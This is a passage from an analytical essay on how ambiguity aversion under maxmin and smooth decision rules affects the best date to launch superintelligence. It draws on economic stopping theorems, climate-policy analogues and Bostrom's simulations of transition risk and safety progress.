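For launches in the next 13 years, account A gives the lower chance, and waiting improves the worst case. After that, B gives the lower chance, and waiting worsens it. The maxmin planner therefore launches after about 13.5 years, when the two accounts give the same chance. This date is best under neither account, but it protects the planner against being badly wrong about either. It does this better than randomizing between the extremes, since even the best-weighted coin flip between launching now and launching in 51 years would guarantee only 66%.

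An ambiguity-neutral planner averages the two accounts. For the same accounts and the same degree of ambiguity aversion, the weights in that average determine whether aversion delays or accelerates the launch. With equal weights, the neutral planner launches after about 11 years, and aversion delays the launch by two and a half years. With 80% on A, the neutral planner waits about 35 years, and aversion brings the launch forward by more than 21 years. The direction changes at a weight of about 53% on A, where the neutral and ambiguity-averse planners both launch after 13.5 years.

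The loss from ambiguity aversion also depends on the weights. With equal weights, launching at 13.5 years instead of 11 lowers the average chance of a good future by about a tenth of a percentage point. With 80% on A, launching at 13.5 years instead of 35 lowers it by about five points.

The maxmin date stays at 13.5 years however confident the planner is in A, as long as B remains in the set, which many people would find hard to accept. A planner who is 99% sure of A would wait about 50 years if ambiguity-neutral but 13.5 under maxmin. Defenders of the rule can reply that it is for planners who think A and B are both possible but cannot attach weights to them, so someone with a trustworthy figure of 99% should not be using it. It then matters whether B is a serious account or merely one that nobody has disproved, and the rule provides no way to tell.

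### Which values go together

Pairing the same four numbers differently can give the opposite result. Suppose one account combines the two pessimistic values, a transition risk of 50% and a hazard of 2%, and the other combines the two optimistic values, 10% and 0.2%. The pessimistic account is worse at every date, so the maxmin planner follows it.

| Accounts the planner considers possible, all equally likely | Neutral date | Maxmin date |
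|---|---|---|
| High p0 with low δ; low p0 with high δ | 10.9 years | 13.5 years |
| High p0 with high δ; low p0 with low δ | 12.2 years | 11.2 years |
| All four combinations | 11.7 years | 11.2 years |

Ambiguity aversion delays the launch if one danger is high when the other is low, but brings it forward slightly if the two rise and fall together, even though each quantity takes the same two values with the same probabilities in both cases. A planner who takes a range for each number from the believers in A and B, then lets the numbers vary separately, ends up in the bottom row. The worst case there combines a transition risk of 50% with a hazard of 2%, which neither group believes.

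The link between p0 and r may matter more. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is very hard to control will probably put the transition risk high today and expect it to fall slowly. Suppose the hazard is 0.2%, and the problem is either hard (p0 is 50% and r is 1%) or easy (p0 is 10% and r is 10%). The hard version is worse at every date. With equal weights, the neutral planner waits 44 years and the maxmin planner waits 110. But if r in the hard version is 0.2% instead of 1%, the maxmin planner launches today. A planner who thinks the problem is hard therefore has to estimate how slowly the risk would fall before deciding whether to wait.

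Gan varies the productivity of safety research in two ways. In one set of calculations, the underlying dangers stay fixed, so less productive research also means a higher chance of catastrophe at full speed. In the other, Gan rescales the dangers to keep this chance at 75%. The right method depends on whether someone's estimate of the overall risk already reflects their view of safety research. Planners face the same choice when they collect forecasts of transition risk, because forecasters rarely state what rate of safety progress they assume.

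### What decides the direction under the smooth rule

The smooth rule uses weights on the accounts, so it avoids the result in which a 1% possibility fixes the date. It also gives a general condition for when ambiguity aversion delays a launch. Write W(T) for the value of launching at date T if a particular model is true, and W′(T) for how much that value changes with another year of waiting. The planner chooses T to maximize

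S(T) = E_μ[φ(W(T))]

with the weights μ and the curve φ as before. Another year of waiting changes S by

E_μ[φ′(W)·W′]

Here φ′ is the slope of φ. For an ambiguity-neutral planner, φ is a straight line and φ′ is constant, so the best date is when E_μ[W′] is zero. At that date, the gains from waiting in some models exactly balance the losses in others.

Now start from that date and bring in the aversion. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the average of W′ is zero, so only the covariance remains:

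E_μ[φ′(W)·W′] = Cov_μ(φ′(W), W′)

For an ambiguity-averse planner, φ flattens as W rises, so φ′ is large in models where W is low. The covariance is positive when W′ also tends to be large in those models. Ambiguity aversion therefore delays the launch when waiting helps more in the models that look worse at the neutral planner's date, and hastens it when waiting helps less in them.

With two accounts, the worst case is the one with the lower percentage at the neutral date. In the example, waiting always helps if A is true, but hurts if B is true over the dates in question. With equal weights, the neutral date is 10.9 years, when A gives 69% and B gives 76%. A looks worse and waiting helps under A, so ambiguity aversion delays the launch. With 80% weight on A, the neutral date is 35.1 years, when A gives 85% and B gives 49%. B looks worse and waiting hurts under B, so ambiguity aversion hastens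 the launch.

How far the date moves depends on the curve. The table compares the square-root curve from the urn example with a much more sharply bent one, φ(x) = −1/x⁹.

| Planner | A and B equally likely | 80% on A |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.9 years | 35.1 years |
| Smooth rule, square-root curve | 11.5 years | 31.7 years |
| Smooth rule, −1/x⁹ curve | 13.1 years | 16.9 years |
| Maxmin rule | 13.5 years | 13.5 years |

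As aversion grows, both columns move towards the maxmin date, one from below and the other from above. With a square-root curve and equally likely accounts, the shift is about eight months. Ambiguity aversion should therefore change the launch date by decades only if the aversion is strong and the accounts disagree in a way that makes the date sensitive to it.

The covariance condition also explains the effect of each quantity on its own. Models with a high p0 look worse and make waiting more useful, so aversion delays the launch when only p0 is unknown. Models with a high δ also look worse but make waiting more harmful, so aversion hastens the launch when only δ is unknown. When only r is unknown, the effect depends on the neutral date. If that date comes before year 1/(δ + r), another year of waiting helps less in the models with slow safety research, and aversion hastens the launch. If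 it comes later, waiting helps more in those models, and aversion delays the launch. With the illustrative values, 1/(δ + r) is 19 years and the neutral date is year 33, so a modest spread in r delays the launch.

Ambiguity about the background hazard or safety research can't make a planner wait who would launch today if ambiguity-neutral. The value of launching today doesn't depend on δ or r, so models that differ only in these two give it the same value, and their covariance is zero. Ambiguity about p0 can make such a planner wait, but only if the extra weight on the dangerous models outweighs the neutral planner's reason for launching.

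The condition shows which way the planner wants to move from the neutral date. The best date is certain to lie in that direction only if S has a single peak, as it does in the examples here. With three or more models, the sign can also depend on the shape of the curve, because a mildly averse planner responds to the general pattern across models, while a strongly averse one responds mostly to the worst model.

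Strzalecki proves in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion* that the maxmin rule is the only model of ambiguity aversion in which a person is indifferent to when uncertainty resolves. Under the other common models, including the smooth rule, people may prefer to find out earlier or later for its own sake. A launch date determines when humanity finds out whether the launch succeeds, so if the planner reconsiders the decision as the years go by, part of the shift in the date could come from this preference rather than from caution about the odds. The calculations above avoid this problem because the planner evaluates every date once, from today.

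### The same pattern in climate policy

Climate economists have applied the smooth rule to a question with a similar structure, where the costs of cutting emissions and the damage from not cutting them both have unknown odds. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010), in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, find that greater ambiguity aversion can lead to more or less cutting, depending on the details of the model. When they apply the rule in a well-known model of the climate and the economy, the value of cutting emissions rises with ambiguity aversion, sometimes by a large amount.

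KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a publisher's summary of a model by Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang, gives the effect of each ambiguity separately. Without ambiguity, the model's best policy cuts emissions by 51.49% relative to business as usual. Aversion to ambiguity about how strongly the climate responds to emissions raises the cut to 56.93%, and aversion to ambiguity about economic damage raises it to 54.11%. Aversion to ambiguity about the cost of cutting emissions lowers it to 48.79%. Ambiguities with opposite effects offset each other, and the relationships a decision maker sees between the unknowns can amplify or cancel these effects.

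Climate policy resembles the choice of a launch date fairly closely. The cost of cutting emissions is like the transition risk, a danger of acting, and climate damage is like the background hazard, a danger of not acting. In each case people who dislike ambiguity move away from the option whose unknowns trouble them most. But a government can adjust emissions cuts every year, while a launch happens once, so the size of the climate effects doesn't show how large the effect on a launch date would be. *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the timing question. It considers uncertainty that operates through several channels at once and examines when greater concern about that uncertainty should make the response more proactive.

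Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, separate a decision maker's attitude to uncertainty about the right model from the pattern of disagreement across models, which they measure with experts' judgments about climate catastrophes. The same distinction applies to the covariance condition, where the attitude is the shape of φ and the pattern is how W and W′ vary together. Asking people how ambiguity averse they are therefore would not reveal whether they should want a delay. One would also need to know how the models of the launch disagree, especially whether the models that look worst are the ones in which waiting helps.

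In other timing problems, ambiguity aversion can have a definite effect on when to act, but that effect may not carry over to launching superintelligence. In a numerical example in *Singular Control in Inventory Management with Smooth Ambiguity* (2025), a more ambiguity-averse inventory manager acts sooner on average. *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning* (2024) uses a curve like φ to study when investors should buy or sell assets affected by the shift to clean energy. Investors and managers in such problems can usually judge the immediate payoff of acting quite well, but a planner launching superintelligence cannot.

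### Choosing the bounds

A maxmin planner who claims to know nothing gets no recommendation. If the transition risk could be 100% and the risk-reduction rate could be zero, every launch date has a worst-case value of zero. Narrowing the ranges slightly produces a recommendation, but it depends on which end the planner trims. Suppose the background hazard is at most 1% a year, the risk-reduction rate is at least 0.1%, and u is 0. A planner who allows a transition risk of up to 90% launches now, one who allows 95% waits 44 years, and one who allows 99% waits 85 years. The switch from launching now to waiting comes at about 91%, and nobody has evidence that can distinguish a worst case of 90% from one of 95%.

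Gan finds a similar dependence in a problem about regulation. A regulator wants to promise both a cap on the monthly chance of catastrophe and a delay to AI development of at most 12 months, and must keep both promises at every level of safety-research productivity it cannot rule out. In Gan's scenario, no policy can guarantee both if productivity might be below 0.57 of the central estimate. A regulator that can rule out productivity below 0.69 can guarantee both by devoting all computing power to safety research before development resumes. If productivity could be arbitrarily low, the regulator cannot safely promise any cap tighter than the final system's unprotected hazard.

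A planner can depend less on the bounds by using a weighted mixture of the best and worst cases, or by choosing the date that minimizes the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between what a date achieves and what the best date would have achieved. In the opening example, the maxmin planner moves from waiting 33 years to launching immediately. If the best estimates are right, launching now does 10 percentage points worse than waiting 33 years. If the worst corner is right, waiting 33 years does only 4 points worse than launching now. Minimizing regret takes this difference into account, while maxmin ignores it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses minimax regret to choose how a company should divide its computing power before anyone knows how safety research works, and finds that committing early to a fixed division loses little unless safety work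 also makes the systems more capable.

Regret still depends on which possibilities the planner admits, and so does a mixture of best and worst cases. The smooth rule replaces the bounds with weights, so its answer depends on the weights instead. In the example with accounts A and B, changing the weight on A from 50% to 80% moves the date under a square-root curve from 11.5 years to 31.7, while replacing the neutral rule with that curve moves it by less than four years in either case. At that level of aversion, a planner's views about the dangers affect the date much more than their attitude to ambiguity does.

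## Theorems on stopping and investing when the odds are unknown

Economists have long studied how ambiguity affects the timing of more ordinary choices, such as accepting a job or building a factory. Like a launch, these are decisions that a person or firm makes once, at a time they choose, and cannot undo. Most of the theorems use the maxmin rule. Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki proved that ambiguity makes a job seeker accept an offer sooner but makes a firm invest later, two results that seem to conflict.

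### Accepting a job

Nishimura and Ozaki (2004), in *Search and Knightian uncertainty*, consider an unemployed worker who accepts the first job offer that reaches her reservation wage, the lowest wage she will take. When she becomes less confident about the distribution of wages, her reservation wage falls, so she accepts sooner.

Kishishita, Nishimura and Ozaki (2023), in *Search and Knightian Uncertainty Revisited*, provide a simple version of the model. For a worker who follows the maxmin rule, the reservation wage R satisfies

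R = c + (β/(1 − β))·(1 − ε)·G(R)

Here c is unemployment pay, and β is the weight on the next period relative to this one. G(R) is the average amount by which an offer exceeds R, counting the excess as zero for offers below R. The worker gives weight 1 − ε to her best estimate of the wage distribution and weight ε to the worst case, so ε is the amount of ambiguity.

Suppose that c is 0, β is 0.9, and her best estimate is that wages are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Her reservation wage is 63 with no ambiguity and 52 if ε is 0.5. She knows the wage she has been offered, and accepting it ends her uncertainty, so pessimism lowers only the value of continuing to search.

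More risk has the opposite effect. If the worker knows that wages are spread evenly between 20 and 80, her reservation wage is 53. If the range widens to between 0 and 100, the average wage stays the same but her reservation wage rises to 63, because she can refuse the new low offers and accept the new high ones. In a laboratory experiment, Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki found that people searched for less time when they did not know the distribution, as the theorem predicts.

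The result depends on how pessimistic the worker is. Kishishita and colleagues consider a worker who puts some weight on the best case as well as the worst. In the example above, a little ambiguity raises her reservation wage if the weight on the best case is more than about 19%. If β is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold falls to about 7%. The paper is preliminary and covers only job search, but it suggests that a small weight on the best case can reverse the maxmin result for very patient decision makers. A planner who faces a background hazard of 0.2% a year and cares only about the long run is more patient than either worker.

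### Building a factory

*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki 2002, a draft of an article published in 2007) studies a firm that owns a patent and must build a factory to use it. It begins with a two-period example in which next year brings either a boom or a slump. The figures below are invented.

The factory costs 100. If the firm builds now, it earns 20 this year, then 160 next year in a boom or 60 in a slump. If it waits, it sees whether there is a boom or a slump and builds only in a boom. Interest is zero for simplicity. The table also includes a firm whose customer has agreed in advance to pay 110, the average of the two profits, for next year's output.

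| What the firm believes about next year | Build now | Build now, with the contract | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds of boom (160) and slump (60) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| More risk: even odds of boom (180) and slump (40) | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| More ambiguity: chance of boom between 30% and 70% | 10 | 30 | 18 |

At even odds, the firm is indifferent between building and waiting. Without the contract, either more risk or more ambiguity makes it wait. Risk makes waiting more attractive, because the firm can profit from the bigger boom and avoid the deeper slump. Ambiguity lowers the value of both options, but it lowers the value of building more. A firm that builds now is exposed to the whole gap of 100 between boom and slump profits, whereas a firm that waits risks only the 60 it would make by building in a boom. Risk therefore raises the value of owning the patent from 30 to 40, while ambiguity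 lowers it to 18.

In the full model, profits fluctuate around a growth trend that the firm does not know exactly. Under the maxmin rule, the firm assumes the lowest growth rate it cannot rule out, μ − κσ, where μ is its best estimate of the rate, σ is the volatility of profits and κ is the degree of ambiguity.

Ambiguity can lower the project value at which the firm builds and still make it wait longer. Suppose the factory costs 100, the firm discounts the future at 10% a year, μ is 2% and σ is 20%. With no ambiguity, the firm builds when yearly profit reaches 14.5 and the project is worth 181. If growth might be as low as zero, the firm values each unit of current profit less. It then builds when the project is worth 156, but profit has to reach 15.6 before the project is worth that much.

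### What remains unknown after acting

The two results are consistent, as the contract column in the table shows. With the contract, building now is worth 30 whatever the odds of a boom, so ambiguity lowers only the value of waiting, and the firm builds at once. Like the job seeker, the firm ends its uncertainty by acting.

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang 2004, final version 2011) uses a general model to separate ambiguity about the payoff from acting from ambiguity about the payoff from continuing. In each period, the decision maker compares the payoff from acting with the payoff from waiting at least one more period, using the least favorable probabilities. Ambiguity always lowers the value of having the choice. If the decision maker knows the payoff from acting, more ambiguity about the payoff from continuing makes them act sooner. If only the payoff from acting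 becomes more ambiguous, they act later. If both become more ambiguous, the direction depends on which payoff falls further.

In their example of a known payoff, an investor can pay 145 for a project now worth 100. The project's value rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods, and money received one period later counts for a fifth as much. At even odds, the investor waits for two rises before investing. If the chance of a rise might be as low as one in four, the investor invests after one rise.

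Miao and Wang also derive formulas for the level at which an investor acts. Let x be the current payoff, I the cost of investing and k = β/(1 − β), with ε and G as before. If the investor receives x once and the uncertainty ends, the trigger satisfies

x − I = k(1 − ε)G(x)

If x is only the first of an endless series of yearly profits, the trigger satisfies

x + k((1 − ε)m + εa) − I = k(1 − ε)G(x)

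where m is the average profit under the investor's best estimate and a is the lowest possible profit. More ambiguity lowers the right-hand side of both equations, which is the value of waiting. In the second equation, it also lowers the value of the project on the left.

These effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and β is 0.9. Without ambiguity, both investors have a trigger of 73 if the cost is 40 in the first case and 490 in the second. Setting ε to 10% lowers the first trigger only to 72 but raises the second to 89. Ambiguity about profits after investing matters more here because it affects every later year. If something similar holds for a launch, doubts about the future after it would outweigh equally large doubts about the wait.

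The paper's closest analogy to a launch is a firm deciding when to close. Staying open brings uncertain profits, and closing brings an outside value, such as the price of its equipment or the profits of a new business. Ambiguity about future profits makes the firm close sooner, and ambiguity about the outside value makes it stay open longer. A society considering a launch is also deciding when to leave its present state for an alternative of unknown value.

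There is some evidence that people behave this way when they know the payoff from acting. Izhakian and Yermack, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, found that executives held stock options longer when the share price was more volatile and tended to exercise them earlier when ambiguity was greater. An executive who exercises an option and sells the shares knows what they will receive that day.

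### Plans that a planner would later abandon

These models let the decision maker reconsider in every period. This is harder under the maxmin rule than in ordinary decision theory, because the plan that looks best today may not look best later, even if the decision maker learns nothing new.

The usual method for timing problems is backward induction, which means starting from the last date and working back, deciding at each step whether to act or continue. *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (Riedel, 2007) shows that this method generally fails under the maxmin rule but works if the set of probability distributions is time-consistent. Loosely, this means that any belief in the set about the coming year can be combined with any belief in the set about later years.

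The two accounts from the previous section show what goes wrong without this property. Account A had the higher transition risk and account B the higher background hazard. The maxmin planner intended to launch after 13.5 years, a launch date at which both accounts gave about a 73% chance of a good future.

Suppose 13.5 years pass without a catastrophe and the planner still thinks both accounts are possible. The danger of the past years no longer matters, and launching now would have about a 75% chance of success under A and 95% under B. A is therefore the worst case again, and since more waiting helps under A, she decides to wait about eight more years. The same thing happens every time she reconsiders, so she does not launch until year 51, the best date under A. Seen from today, that date gives only a 36% chance of a good future under B, so she loses the protection against both accounts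 that justified the original plan.

A time-consistent set prevents this, but it has to include combinations such as B's background hazard during the wait followed by A's transition risk at the launch. The maxmin date for that set is year 11.2, and the planner has no reason to change it later. Launching then gives a 70% chance of a good future under A and 75% under B, so the worse of the two is about three points lower than in the original plan. A planner who can bind her successors, for instance by treaty, could keep the original plan.

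Riedel's *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors* (2009) develops the general theory and uses a minimax theorem to show that the maxmin planner in effect solves an ordinary timing problem using the least favorable belief in a time-consistent set. This belief is easy to find when payoffs always move in the same direction as the uncertain quantity, as a worker's payoff rises with the wage. For more complicated payoffs, Riedel finds that the worst-case belief can change over time, as it can for a barrier option, a financial contract that starts or lapses when a price crosses a set level.

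### Ambiguity about the harm of not acting

*Precautionary Principle and the Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy under Ambiguity* (Asano 2008, published in 2010) applies similar mathematics to a government that can pay a fixed cost to end emissions of a pollutant. The harm per unit of pollution fluctuates around a trend that the government does not know exactly, and the government acts when that harm reaches a trigger level.

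Under the maxmin rule, the government assumes the fastest growth in harm that it cannot rule out. More ambiguity always lowers the trigger if the pollutant never decays, so the government acts sooner. With decay, this holds only under a condition on the model's parameters. Suppose the pollutant never decays, the interest rate is 5% a year and the volatility of harm is 20%. If the government's best estimate is that harm will not grow, but it cannot rule out growth of 2% a year, the trigger falls by almost half. Asano contrasts this with an earlier model by Pindyck, in which more risk makes a government wait longer.

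Asano offers the result as an economic foundation for the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats without waiting for scientific certainty. But the model assumes that the government knows what the policy costs. Ambiguity about the cost would give the government a reason to wait, just as it lowered the best emissions cut in the climate model discussed earlier. Applying Asano's result to superintelligence, with a launch as the remedy for the background hazard, would therefore mean treating the transition risk as known, when it is one of the largest unknowns.

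### Where a launch differs from a job or a factory

Ambiguity about the background hazard resembles the job seeker's ambiguity about future offers, because it lowers the value of waiting but not the value of launching today. Ambiguity about the transition risk or the post-transition value resembles the firm's ambiguity about profits after it builds. In these cases the theorems agree with the covariance rule from the previous section, but the analogies fail in several respects.

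A job seeker sees the wage she is offered and a firm sees its current profit, but nobody can see the transition risk. With the usual illustrative values (a transition risk of 20%, a background hazard of 0.2% a year and u at 0), suppose safety research actually lowers the transition risk by 5% a year, but the planner cannot rule out that it will lower the risk by only 2.5% a year from now on. A planner who was sure of 5% would launch in 33 years. A maxmin planner who could measure the risk each year would launch when it reached 7.4%, in about 20 years. If she could not measure it, she would have to assume that research had been slow in the past as well, and she would launch in 40 years. So pessimism about safety research hastens the launch if the planner can observe the risk, as the search theorem predicts, and delays it if she cannot.

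Delaying a launch also allows time for safety work, which narrows the gap between the best and worst cases. This is why the extra wait under the smooth rule was so short. In Nishimura and Ozaki's model, by contrast, the firm is just as unsure about future growth whenever it builds, so waiting never reduces the ambiguity.

A society that never launches still faces the background hazard, whereas a firm that decides not to build loses nothing more. If u is 0, never launching is worth as little as a failed launch. Suppose safety work cannot lower the transition risk, but a test in ten years will show whether the launch would succeed. Suppose also that u is 1, V is 1,000 and the background hazard is 0.2% a year, which gives a society that never launches an expected 500 more years. With a transition risk of 20%, launching today is worth 800. Waiting for the test is worth 892, because the planner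 can keep the present world if the result is bad. If the transition risk might be as high as 50%, launching today is worth 500 and waiting is worth 745. The advantage of waiting grows from 92 to 245, so pessimism about the launch favors delay, as it does for the firm.

If u is 0, the same test is useless. A bad result saves the planner from a failed launch, but she places no value on the present world she keeps. Waiting reduces the expected value of the launch by 2%, the chance of a background catastrophe during the ten years, whatever the transition risk is. A planner who cares only about the long run therefore gains from waiting only if it makes the launch safer, for example because engineers can fix what the test reveals.

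The theorems' rule that more risk favors waiting also depends on the planner learning something before acting. In the earlier examples, when an ambiguity-neutral planner learned nothing, a wider spread of possible transition risks left the launch date unchanged, and a wider spread of rates of safety progress brought it forward. Replacing the background hazard of 0.2% with equal chances of 0% and 0.4% delays the launch by just over a year. In the example with the test, if the 20% transition risk were instead pure chance on the day, which no test can reveal, waiting ten years would be worth 794, less than the 800 from launching today.

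## Simulations of when to launch superintelligence

The theorems show which way ambiguity moves a decision, but not how large the effect is for AI. Several published models of AI give numerical results, though none of those discussed here uses the maxmin or smooth rule. They can still be used to test pessimism, because a maxmin planner who is unsure of one input acts as if its worst value were true. Replacing each input with its worst plausible value shows how far the launch date moves.

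### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper contains the most detailed simulations. They use a background death rate of one in 40 a year, which a successful launch cuts to one in 1,400. If the only options are launching today and never launching, average remaining life is 1,400 years times the chance of success with a launch and 40 years without one. Launching therefore lengthens average life as long as the transition risk is below 97%.

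When planners can also wait, the best date is

t* = (1/r)·ln(p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1))

where m0 is the death rate before the launch (1/40) and m1 the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400). This is the general formula from earlier with the present counted and V set to 1,400 years. Bostrom states safety progress as the percentage by which the transition risk falls each year. A yearly fall of 10% corresponds to an r of 0.105.

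| Yearly safety progress | Risk today 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | now | now | now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 2% | now | now | 19.7 years | 28.2 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

The 2% row is calculated from his formula because his paper doesn't include one. The paper lists 14.3 years for a risk of 95% and progress of 1%, which looks like a misprint, because the formula gives 31.4 years.

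A planner whose best estimates are a 50% risk and 10% progress waits 9.4 years. If she cannot rule out progress as slow as 2%, under the maxmin rule she launches immediately. If she also cannot rule out a risk of 80%, she waits almost 20 years, and if progress might be as slow as 0.1%, she again launches immediately. The launch date moves back and forth even though each step makes her more pessimistic.

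If a launch today would have an 80% chance of killing everyone and that risk falls by 2% a year, launching now gives an average of 280 more years of life, and waiting 19.7 years gives 411. But about 39% of the people now alive would die during that wait, and the launch would still have a 54% chance of killing everyone else.

The best launch date also depends on how much superintelligence would extend people's lives. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 2% a year, launching now is best only if a successful launch would give people more than about 417 years of remaining life on average. If it would give them 60 years instead of 40, a case Bostrom considers for the choice between now and never, the best date under the formula would be 49 years away. Pessimism about the benefits therefore favors delay, as it did in the general model.

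### Impatience and a better life

People may care less about distant years simply because they are distant. If they discount the future at 3% a year, the 1,400 years of life they expect after a successful launch are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years they expect without superintelligence are worth about 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%.

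With a 50% risk and 2% safety progress, discounting moves the best launch date from today to almost 22 years away. A discount rate of about a third of a percent a year is enough to make some waiting worthwhile. When safety progress is fast, discounting hardly matters, because the planner expects to launch within a few years anyway. At 50% progress, the best date stays at 3.9 years.

Bostrom then supposes that life after a launch is also better. If each year is twice as good as a year now, the planner with a 50% risk, 2% progress and a 3% discount rate goes back to launching immediately. The switch to an immediate launch happens at about 1.8 times. With 10% progress, no improvement in the quality of life justifies an immediate launch at a 50% risk, because a short wait removes much of the danger. Even if life became ten times as good, the planner would wait four years.

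He also finds that a better life after the launch can reverse the effect of impatience. With a 50% risk and 10% safety progress, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% delays the launch from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life afterward is as good as life now. If life becomes twice as good, the same change brings the launch forward from 7.7 years to 5.7, since an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life. The reversal also depends on safety progress. With an 80% risk and 1% progress, more discounting delays the launch even when life becomes twice as good.

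### Risk aversion in the same model

In another set of simulations, Bostrom adds risk aversion. He values a life of x discounted, quality-adjusted years in proportion to x^0.74, so each extra year adds less than the one before. The exponent comes from studies in health economics, which typically find values between 0.65 and 0.85.

With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after a launch, this curve delays the best launch date from 6.7 years to 8.4 when the transition risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The planner accepts a risk of about 21% at launch instead of 25%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, she waits 4.4 years instead of launching at once.

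In each of these simulations the planner knows the transition risk exactly, so a planner who disliked only ambiguity would choose the same launch date as a neutral one.

Risk aversion delays the launch throughout Bostrom's tables, whereas aversion to ambiguity about the background hazard brings it forward. If u is 0, so that only the long run counts, every plan ends in either a good future or nothing. Risk aversion has no effect when there are only two possible outcomes, which is also why it could not explain the choices at Ellsberg's urn. Ambiguity aversion can still move the date by decades.

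Bostrom averages over everyone who dies during the wait before applying the curve, so his planner is averse to the risk of the launch but neutral towards each person's risk of dying while waiting. Applying the curve to each person's own lifespan would make waiting less attractive and would probably shorten his delays somewhat.

### A short pause at the end

Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time until engineers could build the system from any pause they choose after that. He expects a burst of safety progress once the system exists, and in his scenarios the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

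At these rates, the risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years. Over the next five years, at 5% a year, it falls by less than a quarter. If engineers could build the system today, the best pause is therefore 1.3 years for an initial risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for an initial risk of 80% or 99%. Both pauses last until the end of a stage, just before progress slows.

Under steady progress, any increase in the risk changed the launch date once some waiting was worthwhile. When progress is expected to slow, being unsure whether the risk is 20% or 50% does the planner no harm, since ambiguity-neutral and maxmin planners both pause for 1.3 years. Attitude to ambiguity changes the date only if the planner cannot rule out a much higher risk, or doubts that progress will slow when expected.

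When Bostrom also lets the planner speed up development of the system, she often does. Suppose the system would normally be ten years away, launching today would carry a 50% risk, and safety work before the system exists lowers that risk by 5% a year. If she could, she would build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning fast development followed by a pause before launch.

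A higher risk weakens the advice. At 80% the planner launches only 2.8 years early, and at 99% she launches about nine months late. The advice also depends on the burst of safety progress once engineers have the system. If the risk fell at the same rate before and after that point, there would be no reason to rush to build the system in order to pause afterward. Nobody has yet observed such a burst in a superintelligent system, so a maxmin planner could hardly assume one.

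The background death rate affects how long the best pause is. The table gives the best pause when engineers could build the system today and progress in the long middle stage is 5% a year.

| Death rate once the system exists | Pause if the risk is 50% | Pause if the risk is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| doubles to 1 in 20 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| stays at 1 in 40 | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| falls to 1 in 1,400 | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
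| falls to 1 in 1,400, with discounting at 1.5% instead of 3% | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

Pessimism about the background death rate again shortens the wait. Bad news about the death rate has less effect than good news, and at a 50% risk, doubling the rate doesn't change the launch date. A medical breakthrough achieved without superintelligence, such as an effective treatment for aging, would change the date much more. Even expecting such a breakthrough would let people wait for a safer launch.

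The best pause may not be available. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, shorter than most of the pauses in his tables. A longer pause would need governments, and he warns that development could then move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. He also warns that computing hardware could keep improving during the pause, making progress sudden afterwards. For a pessimistic planner, these possibilities mean that the risk might not fall during a pause, or might even rise.

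### Tests and the planner's starting beliefs

Bostrom's last model comes closest to the problem of unknown odds. At first, the planner does not know the system's transition risk. She gives equal probability to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%, which makes the average 50%. Safety work lowers the risk as before. Each time it has cut the risk by another fifth, engineers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner then updates her beliefs and decides whether to launch or continue.

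A few of these tests cannot distinguish a system with a 10% risk from one with a 20% risk, because the first passes nine times out of ten and the second eight times out of ten. They are better at exposing a system that is almost certain to fail. If engineers could build the system today and middle-stage progress is 5% a year, the planner waits an average of 1.4 years when the true initial risk is 1%, 4.9 years when it is 50%, and 8.9 years when it is 99%.

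The choice of equal weights matters, but Bostrom does not vary it. The figures below are original calculations that apply his test rule to more pessimistic starting beliefs. They show how the beliefs change, but not which policy would then be best.

| Starting belief | Average risk just before the first test | After one pass | After a second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal weight on all seven values | 40% | 24% | 13% |
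| half the weight on 99%, the rest spread equally over all seven | 60% | 38% | 20% |
| certain that it is 99% | 79% | 79% | 63% |

A pessimistic planner needs more passed tests to reach any given level of confidence. In this scenario the tests come after about two, seven and twenty months, but the next one comes after about six years, because safety progress has slowed by then. Needing one more pass could delay her by several months or several years.

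A maxmin planner who cannot rule out a 99% risk acts as if that risk were certain, so passed tests don't reassure her as they do other planners. Because of this pessimistic starting belief, she pauses for 6.3 years whatever the tests show and then launches at a risk of about 40%. A planner who follows the smooth rule would give extra weight to high risks without excluding lower ones, so she would wait longer but would still learn from the tests.

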